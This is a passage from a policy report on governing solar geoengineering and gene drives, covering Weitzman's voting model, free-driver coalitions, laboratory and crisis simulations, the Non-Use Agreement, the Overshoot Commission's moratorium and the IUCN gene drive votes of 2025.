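The free driver's choice produces a loss more than seven times as large as the vote does. But a complete ban is almost as good as the vote, with a loss of 4.4 compared with 4.2. Governments that share Weitzman's view of the risks could reasonably decide that a voting system isn't worth the trouble and choose a ban instead.

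That conclusion depends on the weights. If too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, for instance because heat was killing many people, an increase would need only 25% of the votes and the cooling would stop at 0.6°C. Weitzman would have liked states to settle the weights at a constitutional convention, well before any of them knew whether it would want to deploy. Otherwise, states would argue for whichever weights gave them the temperature they wanted.

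### Why would the free driver join?

The state that wants 1.5°C gets 1.5°C without the voting system and 0.1°C with it. Weitzman admitted that he had no good answer to why such a state would join. He could only ask what the alternatives were, and argued that a vote on geoengineering might be slightly easier to arrange than a deal on emissions because states would not first have to divide a large bill.

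His suggestion to give each country votes in proportion to its population makes joining even harder. China and India have a little over a third of the world's people, so together they could block any increase and force any reduction. The United States has about 4%. A government with the aircraft to act alone would give up a great deal by joining in return for such a small share of the votes.

Several other assumptions in Weitzman's model are doubtful. It assumes that every state suffers equally from each degree of error, which he conceded was a very strong assumption. Without it, a vote can produce the wrong result because it counts votes without considering how much each country stands to lose. The model also treats the amount of global cooling as the only choice, whereas a real programme involves choices about latitude, season and particle that favour some regions over others.

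States may also not know what they want. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection of geopolitical studies, notes that climate models give conflicting results on whether solar geoengineering would increase or reduce rainfall in some regions. A government in such a region cannot sensibly choose a precise level of solar geoengineering. It may prefer to keep its options open, which is roughly what several governments did in Nairobi.

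The model also leaves out emissions. Cheap cooling might lead countries to cut emissions less, but Finus and Furini (2022) point out that countries afraid of the side effects might cut them more, to give a free driver less reason to use geoengineering.

### Who could act alone?

Geoengineering is cheap compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, but SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* still puts a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. It would need specialised aircraft that would take many years to develop. Smith (2024) advises planners to assume about two decades between a funded decision and the intended cooling. Other countries would probably notice during that time, and could bargain, threaten or impose sanctions.

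In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme that would lower global temperature by 1°C by the middle of the century and need a hundred or more special aircraft. They found that ten states had the technical ability to do this, but that only two of them, the United States and China, could go ahead alone against strong opposition.

This changes who the free driver could be. In economic modelling, the free driver has been India and other parts of developing Asia, because they expect heavy damage from heat. But wanting the most cooling is not enough if stronger countries object. The two countries strong enough to ignore objections have many other interests at stake, such as trade and alliances. SRM360 concludes that such constraints reduce the incentive for powerful countries to act alone.

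A group of countries could have both the motive and the means to deploy geoengineering. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) modeled such groups in a "global thermostat setting game". They used climate simulations to estimate the effects on each region and let regions form coalitions, which could deploy only if they were powerful enough. Members did best in the smallest coalition that could deploy, because each extra member would have moved the thermostat setting away from the level that suited the others.

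Suppose that any five of the ten states can deploy together, and that a coalition adopts its members' median preference. The five states that want the most cooling would choose 0.6°C. If they admitted the other five, the median would fall to between 0.3 and 0.4°C. The three states that want 0.6°C or more would then be worse off, so they have a reason to exclude the other five.

Emissions agreements have the opposite problem. Their members want more countries to join and share the cost, while outsiders prefer to benefit without paying. When a coalition sets the global temperature, outsiders want to join and members may refuse them. Whether any country can join is therefore an important test of a coalition that claims to act for the world. Ricke and colleagues also doubted that one small actor could sustain a programme that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would intervene.

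More recent models add detail. *SRM on the table* (Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2023) requires a coalition to hold a minimum share of global political or economic power. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions* (Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues) simulates more than 1,800 possible coalitions under different assumptions about the climate and the economy. All of these models still treat a region as a single actor with fixed preferences, although an election could change a government's position halfway through the two decades of preparation.

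### Students at the controls

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested free driving in a laboratory. They recruited 144 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions did not mention the climate. In the main part, six teams played together for 15 rounds.

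In each round a team received 150 tokens and decided how many units to produce, at 4 tokens each. What mattered was the total produced by all six. Two teams did best if the total was 2, two if it was 6, and two if it was 10, and each team lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the total missed its ideal. At a total of 6, the group as a whole would keep

900 − 24 − 160 = 716 tokens,

where 24 is the cost of production and 160 the loss to the four teams that wanted something else. At a total of 10, production would cost 40 and the teams would lose 240, leaving 620 tokens, or 87% of the best result.

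The students produced 9.8 on average, close to the theoretical prediction of 10. The groups earned 82% of the maximum possible. The teams that wanted 10 did nearly all of the production and earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2.

Half of the groups played a second version, in which teams could also produce negative units. These represent counter-geoengineering, in which a country releases something that warms the planet to cancel out another country's cooling. No team could then impose an extreme, and the average total was 5.97, almost exactly the best level. But the groups kept only 34% of the best possible earnings, half of what theory predicted, and all three types of team did worse than in the first version.

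Some of that loss, 22% of the best possible earnings, went on production that other teams cancelled out. The larger part, 44%, came from wild swings in the total, which was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or less in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. The researchers think teams avoided extreme moves to prevent an escalation, which made them harder to predict. With only two teams, the swings cost just 8%, so having more countries involved made the losses from swings much larger.

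The experiment is good evidence that people free-drive when the rules allow it. The exact percentages are less informative, because earnings include the tokens that teams received at the start, and giving teams more tokens would have made every result look closer to the best. Teams also could not talk to one another, as governments constantly do, and they had no treaties, sanctions or armed forces, which could restrain a free driver or make a conflict far more dangerous.

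Theorists disagree about how seriously to take counter-geoengineering. In the model by Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, the result depends on how much countries' preferred temperatures differ. Finus and Furini describe work in which the threat leads either to cooperation or to escalation, but they find the scenario "a bit far-fetched". No country has a programme to warm the planet deliberately, and a country that wanted to stop a neighbour's aerosols would more likely start with trade sanctions.

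### Three simulated negotiations

With funding from ARIA, Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and researchers from two London universities also ran three two-day crisis simulations in which people negotiated in person. Young and Ina Möller had argued in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) that research should pay more attention to rivalry between states.

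The 35 participants were academics, campaigners, policy experts and practitioners from several countries. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. ARIA reports that none of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection. Concerns about sovereignty and strategic competition shaped the talks more than concerns about the climate. Players used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect experiments at home, and often ignored the scientists in the room, especially early on. Those playing countries that could not check scientific claims for themselves were at a disadvantage.

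This looks a lot like Nairobi, partly because the organisers designed the exercises to mirror present-day tensions and players who are given red lines tend to defend them. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference announcement by the organisers, describes the workshops as a way to study decisions in "non-ideal scenarios". Three runs cannot show how likely real talks are to fail, but they are more useful for finding where talks get stuck. The dispute over what counts as research is a more specific obstacle than a general lack of trust.

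The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) presents four scenarios for 2036, developed with more than 250 people and a separate panel of 22 experts. In one, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In another, a country accuses a rival of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the claim. The think tank found that climate officials and security officials were discussing the technology separately. It also found that independent monitoring of who is doing what in the atmosphere would be useful to countries whatever their position.

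Monitoring may be easier to agree on than a voting rule because it does not settle who decides. The African group would want monitoring to detect violations of a ban, and the United States would want it to detect a Chinese programme. But governments might well disagree about who could see the data, since even the modest repository proposed in 2024 was not agreed, and Russia and the United States objected to sharing some security assessments.

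### Do gene drives have free drivers?

Weitzman's argument about aerosols also applies to anything else cheap that one country can impose on others and that they cannot undo. An invasive gene drive is harder for other countries to undo than aerosols are, because it keeps copying itself. A drive released to eliminate New Zealand's possums would be a clear case of free driving if it reached Australia, because New Zealand, which wanted fewer possums, would have decided for both countries.

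Malaria mosquitoes fit this pattern less well. Most malaria deaths are in Africa, and a drive in an African mosquito would mainly affect the countries where that species lives. Many of those countries also have malaria and would share the benefit. Some might free-ride, letting a neighbour pay for development and monitoring while the mosquitoes spread protection across the border. The affected countries of a region are a more natural electorate than the whole world. A global vote would make little sense because most of the voters would have neither the mosquito nor the disease.

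With geoengineering, states can compromise on an amount of cooling between zero and 1.5°C, such as 0.1°C. They can only vote yes or no on a gene drive that spreads from a few animals, because it has no intermediate level. Drives that spread only once carriers exceed a threshold share of the population would allow some compromise, if they stayed where people released them.

The assumption of equal losses also fails badly. Suppose ten countries share a mosquito species. One has a great deal of malaria and would gain 20 from a release of gene-drive mosquitoes, while the other nine have little and would each lose 1. The release would produce a net gain of 11, but nine of the ten countries would vote against it. If the country that gains paid each neighbour 1.5 for its consent, or 13.5 in total, all ten would be better off. Weitzman left out such payments. Asking a poor country to pay its neighbours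 for permission to save its children would be hard to defend, but donors could pay instead.

Irreversibility is the largest difference between gene drives and solar geoengineering. In Weitzman's system, a quarter of the votes can reduce the cooling again, which protects states that change their minds or get bad news. A vote could not undo an invasive gene drive after it has spread, so the threshold for a first release should be higher than his formula suggests, at least if people would learn something by waiting.

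A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Say a release would bring a benefit of 10 a year with a probability of 90%, and damage of 50 a year with a probability of 10%. The expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 a year,

which favours a release. If people could reverse it, they should go ahead, and undo it if it proved harmful. If they couldn't, but one more year of research would reveal which case was true, they should wait. They would lose 4 in the first year and then gain 9 a year on average instead of 4, because they would never release the harmful version.

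A year of cage trials and population modelling will not reveal everything, and some effects on ecosystems may appear only after a release. If further research would teach little, the calculation favours releasing now, because a working drive might save some of the people who would die of malaria during each year of delay.

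## What new arrangements are proposed for geoengineering?

Academics, campaigners and former politicians drafted most of the proposals for governing geoengineering, and governments wrote very few. The proposals concentrate on solar geoengineering, partly because the London treaties already give governments a basis for governing marine geoengineering. They range from an agreement among states never to develop the technology to a committee of powerful states that would decide when to use it.

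### The Non-Use Agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics published an open letter calling for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. They believe today's international institutions cannot govern deployment fairly or effectively, and that governments should therefore stop the technology before anyone can use it. Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, counted more than 490 academic supporters from 61 countries and over 1,900 civil society organisations. The number of academic supporters has since passed 600.

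The campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, and the response to UNEP by Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues set out five commitments for a government that joined:

1. Its funding agencies would not support the development of solar geoengineering, at home or through international institutions.
2. It would ban outdoor experiments.
3. It would grant no patents on the technology.
4. It would not deploy systems that others had developed.
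5. It would not support making solar geoengineering an official policy option in international bodies.

Ordinary climate science could continue, and Gupta and colleagues think governments could even allow computer modelling of solar geoengineering, depending on how strict they wanted to be. The ban on outdoor experiments is the most restrictive commitment because it has no minimum size, so it would cover a balloon that released one kilogram of particles.

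Gupta and colleagues leave the legal form open. Governments could start with a resolution of the UN General Assembly or a joint declaration by the European Union and the African Union, neither of which would be binding. If they later negotiated a treaty, each member would probably have one vote, perhaps with special rights for the most vulnerable countries. Members could check on one another through inspections, formal complaints, panels of independent experts and a shared database (a "clearing house") where governments would report research and patents. Each member would also need penalties in its national law for companies that broke the rules.

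### How well do older bans fit?

Gupta and colleagues studied existing bans on weapons, pollution and mining as possible models for governing geoengineering. They found no ban that governments could copy in full, but many elements they could reuse.

| Precedent | What governments could copy | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban (1997) | Campaigners and a few willing states started it despite US opposition | One outsider's mines do not affect every member |
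| Chemical weapons ban (1993) | It covers development as well as use, and has inspectors | A research balloon may look the same whatever its purpose |
| Antarctic mining ban (1991) | States agreed on it before any mining began, and can reconsider it after 50 years | No country urgently needed the minerals |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | It covers all nuclear tests, military or peaceful | It has never taken effect |
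| US limits on funding for human cloning | A government can withhold public money without a treaty | Private money can replace it |

The landmine treaty is the campaign's best example of a ban that powerful states did not join. Gupta and colleagues point out that it influenced American conduct abroad even though the United States never joined. But a partial landmine ban still protects people because every army that gives up mines makes some fields safer, whereas a partial ban on aerosols protects nobody if one outsider has the aircraft to change the climate for all the members. Members may also leave under pressure. In 2025 five European countries, worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and a government facing lethal heat might likewise leave a non-use agreement.

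The chemical weapons treaty is a better model for separating science from development. States banned the weapons without stopping work on medicines or industrial chemicals, because the ban depends on what a chemical is for. Any member can also demand a "challenge" inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Gupta and colleagues wrongly write that the inspection needs a three-quarters majority to proceed, which would be a much weaker rule. Inspectors of solar geoengineering would have trouble judging purpose, however, because scientists studying ozone and engineers preparing a deployment might fly similar instruments.

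The Antarctic mining ban comes closest in timing. It allows scientific research under certain conditions, and its members can lift it only if binding safeguards replace it. A non-use agreement could include a similar review, although its supporters might fear that a fixed review date would encourage companies to wait.

New bans can take a long time. Gupta and colleagues trace the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons to a 1998 initiative by a few states. The 122 states that adopted it did not vote to do so until 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

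### Would a ban leave governments ignorant in an emergency?

Critics of non-use worry most that heat will be killing large numbers of people and nobody will know whether aerosols would help. *Governing Solar Radiation Management* (Chhetri, Chong et al., 2018) cites an estimate that it would take roughly twenty years of research to learn how to deploy the technology responsibly, if that is possible at all. On that estimate, governments that began full research in 2027 might have an answer by 2047, but if they banned development until 2045 and then changed their minds, they might not have one until 2065.

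The campaign replies, as it did to UNEP, that the most serious risks are political and that research cannot remove them. The twenty-year estimate also shows that solar geoengineering is a poor emergency tool even without a ban.

This reply is convincing about control but less convincing about ignorance, because the ban would prevent small outdoor tests that could show how a new particle behaves in the stratosphere. A desperate government might then deploy something nobody had tested.

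The ban would also restrain only the states that accepted it. The United States and China, the two countries that Horton and colleagues judged able to deploy aerosols despite strong opposition, do not support non-use. Gupta and colleagues answer that a non-use agreement could have an effect without being universal. If most countries rejected the technology, other governments would find it harder to justify large programmes, and private funders would see little chance of using the results. That could well discourage a university or a foundation, but it seems less likely to stop a major power that believed its rival was preparing to deploy.

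### A moratorium that allows research

The Climate Overshoot Commission, named for warming beyond 1.5°C, would forbid much less. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired its twelve members, who included former heads of government, ministers and academics. In *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023), the commission asked countries to suspend deployment and any outdoor experiment that carried a risk of significant harm across borders. The suspension would apply whatever the purpose, so calling a large programme research would not exempt it.

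The law professor Edward Parson, who advised the Commission's secretariat, explained the moratorium's design in Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023). Each government would adopt the moratorium voluntarily, without waiting for a treaty, and urge others to do the same. Each government would apply it to its own agencies, everyone on its territory, and its citizens and companies abroad. The moratorium would last until there was enough knowledge for an informed decision and an adequate system for making it. The Commission set no end date and did not define either condition in detail.

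The moratorium's threshold, a risk of significant cross-border harm, comes from the no-harm rule. The moratorium would be stricter than that rule, because even a state that took all reasonable care could not go ahead while the risk remained.

Smaller experiments could continue if researchers worked only in countries with effective environmental regulation and published their data, methods and funding. Companies seeking a profit would not lead the research, which would exclude Stardust because it has private investors. Fossil fuel interests would not pay for the research. Parson adds that scrutiny would increase with the size of an experiment, perhaps starting when national law requires an environmental impact assessment.

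Climate Analytics (2023), a climate research institute, supported a moratorium on deployment but objected that it was unclear who would define transboundary harm. In practice each government would judge its own projects, which is also the main weakness of the CBD's decision X/33. A numerical limit would be easier to check. For example, governments could forbid any project from releasing more than 100 tonnes of sulfur compounds. About 2°C of cooling would take an estimated 20 million tonnes, so if the effect were proportional, 100 tonnes would cool the planet by about 0.00001°C, too little for any government to notice. A serious attempt at deployment would exceed the limit. Other particles would need their own limits.

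### Does research make deployment likelier?

Climate Analytics also argued that allowing any tests would weaken the will to ban deployment. Chhetri and colleagues list a similar risk of research, which they call lock-in, as well as the risk that politicians will use the prospect of a technical fix as an excuse to cut emissions less.

Parson replies that the moratorium itself would guard against a rush to deployment. The Commission also wanted an independent international review of the science every few years. Parson describes clear points at which research programmes could stop if the results did not justify continuing.

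Nobody has measured how strong the pressure to deploy is. Public controversy ended Harvard's balloon project and the spraying in Alameda, so small academic experiments have not been hard to stop. Stardust differs because its investors expect a return. The pressure to deploy may depend more on who pays for the research than on whether it takes place outdoors. If so, the Commission's condition on profit is more useful than a general ban on experiments, but the condition would bind companies only if a government made it law.

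Parson expected governments to propose a moratorium at the UN climate conference of December 2023 or at UNEA in 2024. In its draft at UNEA, Switzerland asked only for an expert group. The Paris Peace Forum, which had hosted the Commission, included the recommendation in its contribution to the UN's Pact for the Future. No government appears to have adopted the moratorium.

### The Oxford Principles and later codes

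Other proposals deal mainly with how scientists do research. In 2009 a group of British academics sent a parliamentary committee five principles for all kinds of geoengineering. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, reproduce and explain them:

1. Governments or international bodies should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions about it.
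3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish all results, including negative ones.
4. An independent body should assess the impacts.
5. Robust rules should be in place before anyone decides on deployment.

The committee endorsed the principles in 2010, and the British government later did the same. The principles are based on the assumption that at least some research should take place, so supporters of non-use want stricter arrangements.

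The second principle, the most demanding, is that researchers should notify and consult the people affected and ideally obtain their consent. The text says that stratospheric aerosols would probably require global agreement, but it does not define "affected". Harvard's test flight in Sweden would have released nothing, so it would hardly have affected the Saami people physically, but it conflicted with their beliefs about nature. Rayner and colleagues recognise that counting moral and cultural effects would give many more people a say and make decisions harder.

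The first principle led philosophers to argue over whether geoengineering is a public good. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Gardiner (2013), in *Why geoengineering is not a ‘global public good’*, argued that stratospheric sulfur does not fit this definition and that the label is ethically misleading. Morrow (2014), in *Why geoengineering is a public good, even if it is bad*, replied that it meets both conditions. A country that does not want the new climate still cannot be excluded from it, so a public good in this technical sense need not be beneficial. Rayner and colleagues intend the principle more broadly, to mean that governments should manage the technology for everyone's benefit. They leave open whether some people may lose if others gain more, and whether the losers, such as a country that gets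 less rain, must actually receive compensation.

A more practical complaint, made in a 2012 *Nature* editorial, was that the principles do not tell researchers what to do. Rayner and colleagues answered that no detailed rule could suit both a machine that captures carbon and a plane that sprays sulfur. They compared the principles to doctors' duty not to be negligent, which is useful even though nobody can list every negligent act in advance. According to REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles*, researchers would have to show how they had met all five principles at each "stage gate", such as the move from a prototype to a field trial.

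British funders had already tried a stage gate on the SPICE project, which planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high. They postponed the trial in 2011 because they wanted more public discussion, and the team abandoned it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The stage gate worked because the funders could withhold money, so it would not have worked against Make Sunsets, which sold its own credits and needed no grant.

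Later codes have a similar limit. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* describes a 2023 framework from the White House science office that encouraged open data, public consultation and periodic reviews of research. ARIA's conditions are more specific, but they too apply only to the teams it funds.

### Many bodies instead of one

If no single institution can govern solar geoengineering, several could share the work, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric governance. In *Solar radiation management*, Nicholson, Jinnah and Gillespie (2018) proposed it as a way to prevent uncontrolled development while allowing useful research, involving the public and keeping the focus on emissions. They suggested three early steps: a system for making research transparent, a global forum for public engagement, and discussion of solar geoengineering in the global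 stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress.

All three researchers also contributed to the longer plan by Chhetri and colleagues, a group that included supporters and opponents of the technology. Under that plan, national governments would strengthen impact assessments, and funders would require grantees to follow a code of conduct. UN agencies would coordinate their work, perhaps through the existing board of their chief executives. Regional organisations would prepare for disputes between neighbouring countries. Each of these bodies would enforce only its own rules.

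The plan's main advantage is speed, because governments would not have to wait for each other. Chhetri and colleagues also argue that countries find it easier to join international agreements that resemble their existing national policies. Jinnah and Dove (2025) describe the present arrangements as "actually quite rich", so there is already something to coordinate.

But sharing the work can leave nobody responsible for the hardest decision, which is whether to deploy. A research council can refuse a grant and an environment ministry can refuse a permit, but neither can stop a foreign government from deploying aerosols. Langshaw Power (2024) points out that a system with several levels has to decide which level handles which tasks. Supporters could reply that their proposals were for research, and that institutions used to cooperating would be better prepared to decide on deployment. That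 reply is reasonable as long as nobody is close to deploying. Chhetri and colleagues concede that secret government programmes would "deeply erode" the benefits of their plan.

They hoped their recommendations would be carried out by about 2025, but most of the international ones have not been. The next global stocktake is due in 2028, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement and would not have to report anything.

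### A world commission

States may need somewhere to discuss these designs before they can choose among them. Parson (2017), in *Starting the Dialogue on Climate Engineering Governance*, proposed a world commission with authority from political leaders, a broad mandate and members from many countries. At first it would explore the problem without making decisions.

In Chhetri and colleagues' version, the UN General Assembly would create the commission and the Secretary-General would appoint its members. The members would consider whether the world needed solar geoengineering at all, whether to recommend a moratorium and how to handle patents. A separate forum would bring in Indigenous peoples, young people, local governments and others whom diplomats often overlook. The model was the Brundtland Commission, whose 1987 report made "sustainable development" a common aim of governments.

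The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so it could create a commission even if a few governments objected. That would avoid the consensus rule that let opposing groups block the drafts in Nairobi.

A fair objection to a UN commission is that there are already plenty of reports on geoengineering. A commission may also influence the debate by its choice of subject. When organisers were preparing the Climate Overshoot Commission, Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering supporters plan to set up a new climate overshoot commission* (2022) complained that they were presenting overshoot as almost inevitable, and that the promise of a technical fix was already reducing the urgency of deeper change. Chhetri and colleagues would answer that earlier expert groups, including their own, appointed themselves, while a UN commission would have a mandate from governments. They also wanted the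 UN commission's terms to state that solar geoengineering could never replace emission cuts.

A mandate would make the commission more legitimate but would not oblige anyone to follow its advice. Chhetri and colleagues modeled the public forum on the World Commission on Dams because it included communities displaced by dams alongside governments and builders. Yet China and India, two of the largest dam builders, rejected that commission's guidelines. The countries most able to deploy geoengineering could likewise reject the advice of a geoengineering commission.

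### Assessments and a register of experiments

An international assessment of the science and a register of research projects would both collect information without forbidding anything. The Climate Overshoot Commission and the UN Scientific Advisory Board both favour regular assessments. Chhetri and colleagues proposed national registers, which would feed an international database and cover publicly funded projects and, as far as possible, private ones.

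Even this could fail, as the dispute over a repository at UNEA in 2024 showed. But supporters of a ban also need information, and Gupta and colleagues include a clearing house among their own options for monitoring non-use.

Secret experiments are a harder problem, because a voluntary register would list only the careful teams. Funders and journals could help by refusing to fund or publish experiments that were not registered beforehand. Leading medical journals began requiring registration of clinical trials in 2005, and it became normal practice. Companies that do not need to publish could still avoid registering unless their governments required them to report. The United States already requires notice of weather modification, so it could begin by adding more detailed questions about solar geoengineering to its form.

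### A club of capable states

None of these proposals settles who would decide on deployment. Some advocates of research would leave the decision to the states powerful enough to deploy geoengineering. Gupta and colleagues, who oppose this idea, describe a version in which an executive committee of powerful countries would make binding decisions and an assembly of the other countries could only advise.

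The case for such a club is that major powers, especially the United States, would refuse to be outvoted. Of about 190 states, around 130 are developing countries. A two-thirds vote takes 127 states, so the developing countries could win one on their own if they stayed united. If a proposal instead needed a majority in each group, it would have to win 66 of the 130 developing countries and 31 of the 60 others. That would give industrialised countries a collective veto, but the United States could still be outvoted.

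Several international bodies already favour powerful or wealthy members. The five permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes, and votes at the World Bank depend on financial contributions. Under the Antarctic Treaty, countries must do substantial research on the continent to gain a vote, which excludes most poor countries.

Gupta and colleagues object that these arrangements preserve inequalities from the colonial era and that most developing countries would reject another such arrangement. The strongest defence of a club is that without one, a single power might deploy geoengineering with no rules. A club could at least publish its criteria, admit any country that accepted them and compensate those harmed. But Ricke and colleagues found that members gain by keeping others out, so the founding agreement would need to give outsiders a right to join. Even then, a club would be better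 than unilateral action, but a country with no vote on decisions affecting its rainfall would not consider it legitimate.

Other voting rules would favour different countries. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if the purpose is to help the vulnerable, the logical executive committee would consist of groups such as the African Union and the Alliance of Small Island States. No international body gives countries more votes because they are more vulnerable. Weil would give countries more influence over deployment as a reward for cutting emissions. This could make cooling and emission cuts support each other, but states would first have to agree on how much each should cut. Under the Paris Agreement, they set their own targets. Like Weitzman, Weil would have states agree on the basic rules before they know which rules would benefit them.

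### Which proposals have support?

Non-use had the clearest political support by late 2026. Africa's environment ministers have called for it and reaffirmed their rejection of stratospheric aerosols, and Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also count Pacific island states as allies. None of this is a treaty negotiation. Switzerland and its co-sponsors backed an international assessment at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019.

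Almost everything in the table could begin without a new treaty. A treaty would be needed to bind states to non-use, give foreign inspectors a right of entry, or make a club's decisions legally binding on other countries.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it would allow or forbid | Who would decide and check | Government backing by late 2026 | Possible first step without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
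| Non-Use Agreement | Willing states | No public funding for development, patents, outdoor tests or deployment | Each government; inspectors under a later treaty | African environment ministers support non-use; Mexico announced a ban on experiments | National bans or a UN resolution |
| Overshoot Commission's moratorium | Willing states | No deployment or tests that risk significant cross-border harm; smaller tests allowed | Each government, with regular scientific reviews | No known adoption | National declarations |
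| Oxford Principles and research codes | Researchers, funders and regulators | Research allowed under conditions | Mostly funders, who can withhold money | British endorsement in 2010; White House framework in 2023 | Conditions in grants |
| Polycentric governance | Existing national and international bodies | Research allowed under each body's rules | Each body within its own mandate | Some national measures, but no joint plan | Agreements between agencies |
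| World commission | Members appointed by the UN, with a public forum | Forbids nothing; could recommend a moratorium | Commissioners advise; nothing to enforce | No known sponsor | A General Assembly resolution |
| Assessment and register | Scientists, funders and governments | Forbids nothing; asks for disclosure | Scientific panels and national registries | Switzerland and co-sponsors for an assessment in 2019 | National reporting rules and funders' conditions |
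| Club of capable states | A few powerful countries | Deployment only with the club's approval | An executive committee; members could put pressure on outsiders | No known sponsor | An informal agreement among members |

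## What new arrangements are proposed for gene drives and for risky science in general?

Since 2016, campaigners have asked three international meetings for a moratorium on gene drives and lost each time, most recently by a single vote. Research funders have written principles for gene drive research, and engineers have worked on drives designed to stay where people release them.

### The campaigns of 2016 and 2018

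At the CBD's meeting in Mexico in December 2016, environmental activists wanted governments to ban gene drives because of the risk of accidental release, but governments only urged caution in testing. Andrea Crisanti, who works on gene drives at Imperial College London, said a moratorium "would have been a disaster for developing the technology" (Krisch, *UN Rejects Calls for Moratorium on Gene Drive Research*). One team then hoped to begin field trials in Africa as soon as 2024, but no such trial has begun, even without a moratorium.

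Campaigners tried again in Egypt in 2018 and got the three conditions of decision 14/19 instead, which several of them still celebrated. Jim Thomas of ETC Group argued that because a spreading drive could affect people over a very wide area, the clause on seeking or obtaining their consent might in practice be a very high barrier to any release (reported in Saez, 2018, *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*). La Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement, thought the UN should have agreed a clear moratorium. Nobody has yet applied to release a gene drive, so no government has had to decide how much the clause restricts a release.

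The demands at the CBD have since become more modest. In July 2026, Third World Network published its recommendations for that year's decision on synthetic biology. It did not ask for a moratorium, but it wanted the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups extended to the consultants who write studies for those groups.

### The IUCN votes of October 2025

The campaign for a full moratorium moved to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), best known for its Red List of threatened species. IUCN has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states, over 100 government agencies and more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations. Its resolutions do not bind states. But its members include many of the groups that might one day use a gene drive against rats or mice on islands, and a conservation body's approval or disapproval would influence governments.

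IUCN members voted on two motions in Abu Dhabi. Motion 133, sponsored by the French pollinator charity POLLINIS, asked members not to consider releasing genetically modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in natural ecosystems, including those with gene drives. Laboratory research could continue. The draft sent to the plenary, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, would have continued the pause until a later congress voted to end it. The congress meets every four years, so the pause would have lasted until at least 2029.

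Motion 87 was a policy on synthetic biology that IUCN had been preparing for several years. Representatives of 15 members met as a "citizens' assembly" and produced 80 recommendations. A working group wrote the text, and two rounds of review brought more than 800 comments. The German government and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the work, according to IUCN (2025).

Under the policy, decision-makers should judge each use of synthetic biology separately. They should assess its risks and benefits independently of each other, and consider alternatives and the consequences of doing nothing. The policy explicitly neither supports nor opposes the technology (IUCN, 2025). Its wording on consent is firmer than the CBD's. It says developers should acknowledge the right of communities "to agree or not agree" at every stage, though in line with national law. For effects across borders,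 it calls only for the authorities concerned to collaborate, so it would not give a neighbouring country a right to refuse.

A group of members considered merging the two motions but preferred to keep them separate. The policy passed on 14 October. The next day the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian member, objected that the moratorium would contradict decision 14/19, the CBD text that campaigners had welcomed in 2018. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) describes a long debate, which members narrowly voted to end. They then approved five amendments to the moratorium motion and narrowly rejected the amended text. Minderoo's objection was legally weak, because the CBD decision sets conditions for considering a release and does not stop a conservation body from asking its members for more restraint.

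Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) and Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* both report that the policy won 88% of the vote, and the Truthdig article adds that the moratorium lost by one vote. IUCN's official slides, *6th Sitting vote results* (2025) and *8th Sitting vote results* (2025), record the outcomes without counts in their text. A motion needs a majority in each of two chambers, one for governments and public authorities and the other for non-governmental and Indigenous organisations, according to Comité français de l'UICN's *Congrès mondial de l'Union internationale pour la conservation de la nature* (2025). The one-vote margin may therefore apply to only one chamber, while the other had a clearer majority.

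### How each side read the result

Revive & Restore, an American group that funds genetic work on endangered species, called the policy "a mandate to responsibly scale innovative approaches". Beyond GM, a British campaign group, interpreted the policy in nearly the same way but disapproved of it. Its article *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), published by GMWatch, called the policy a "global green light" but conceded that the votes had no legal weight in any country.

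The text supports neither reading. The policy requires a separate assessment for each project, and members may use it to reject a project, so it is not a mandate to expand the technology. In the resolution adopting it, members also asked IUCN's leadership to promote extra precautionary safeguards for releases into natural ecosystems. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, the gene drive researchers' own coalition, described the policy more accurately in its *Outcome Statement IUCN World Conservation Congress 2025* (2025) as "not a blanket endorsement".

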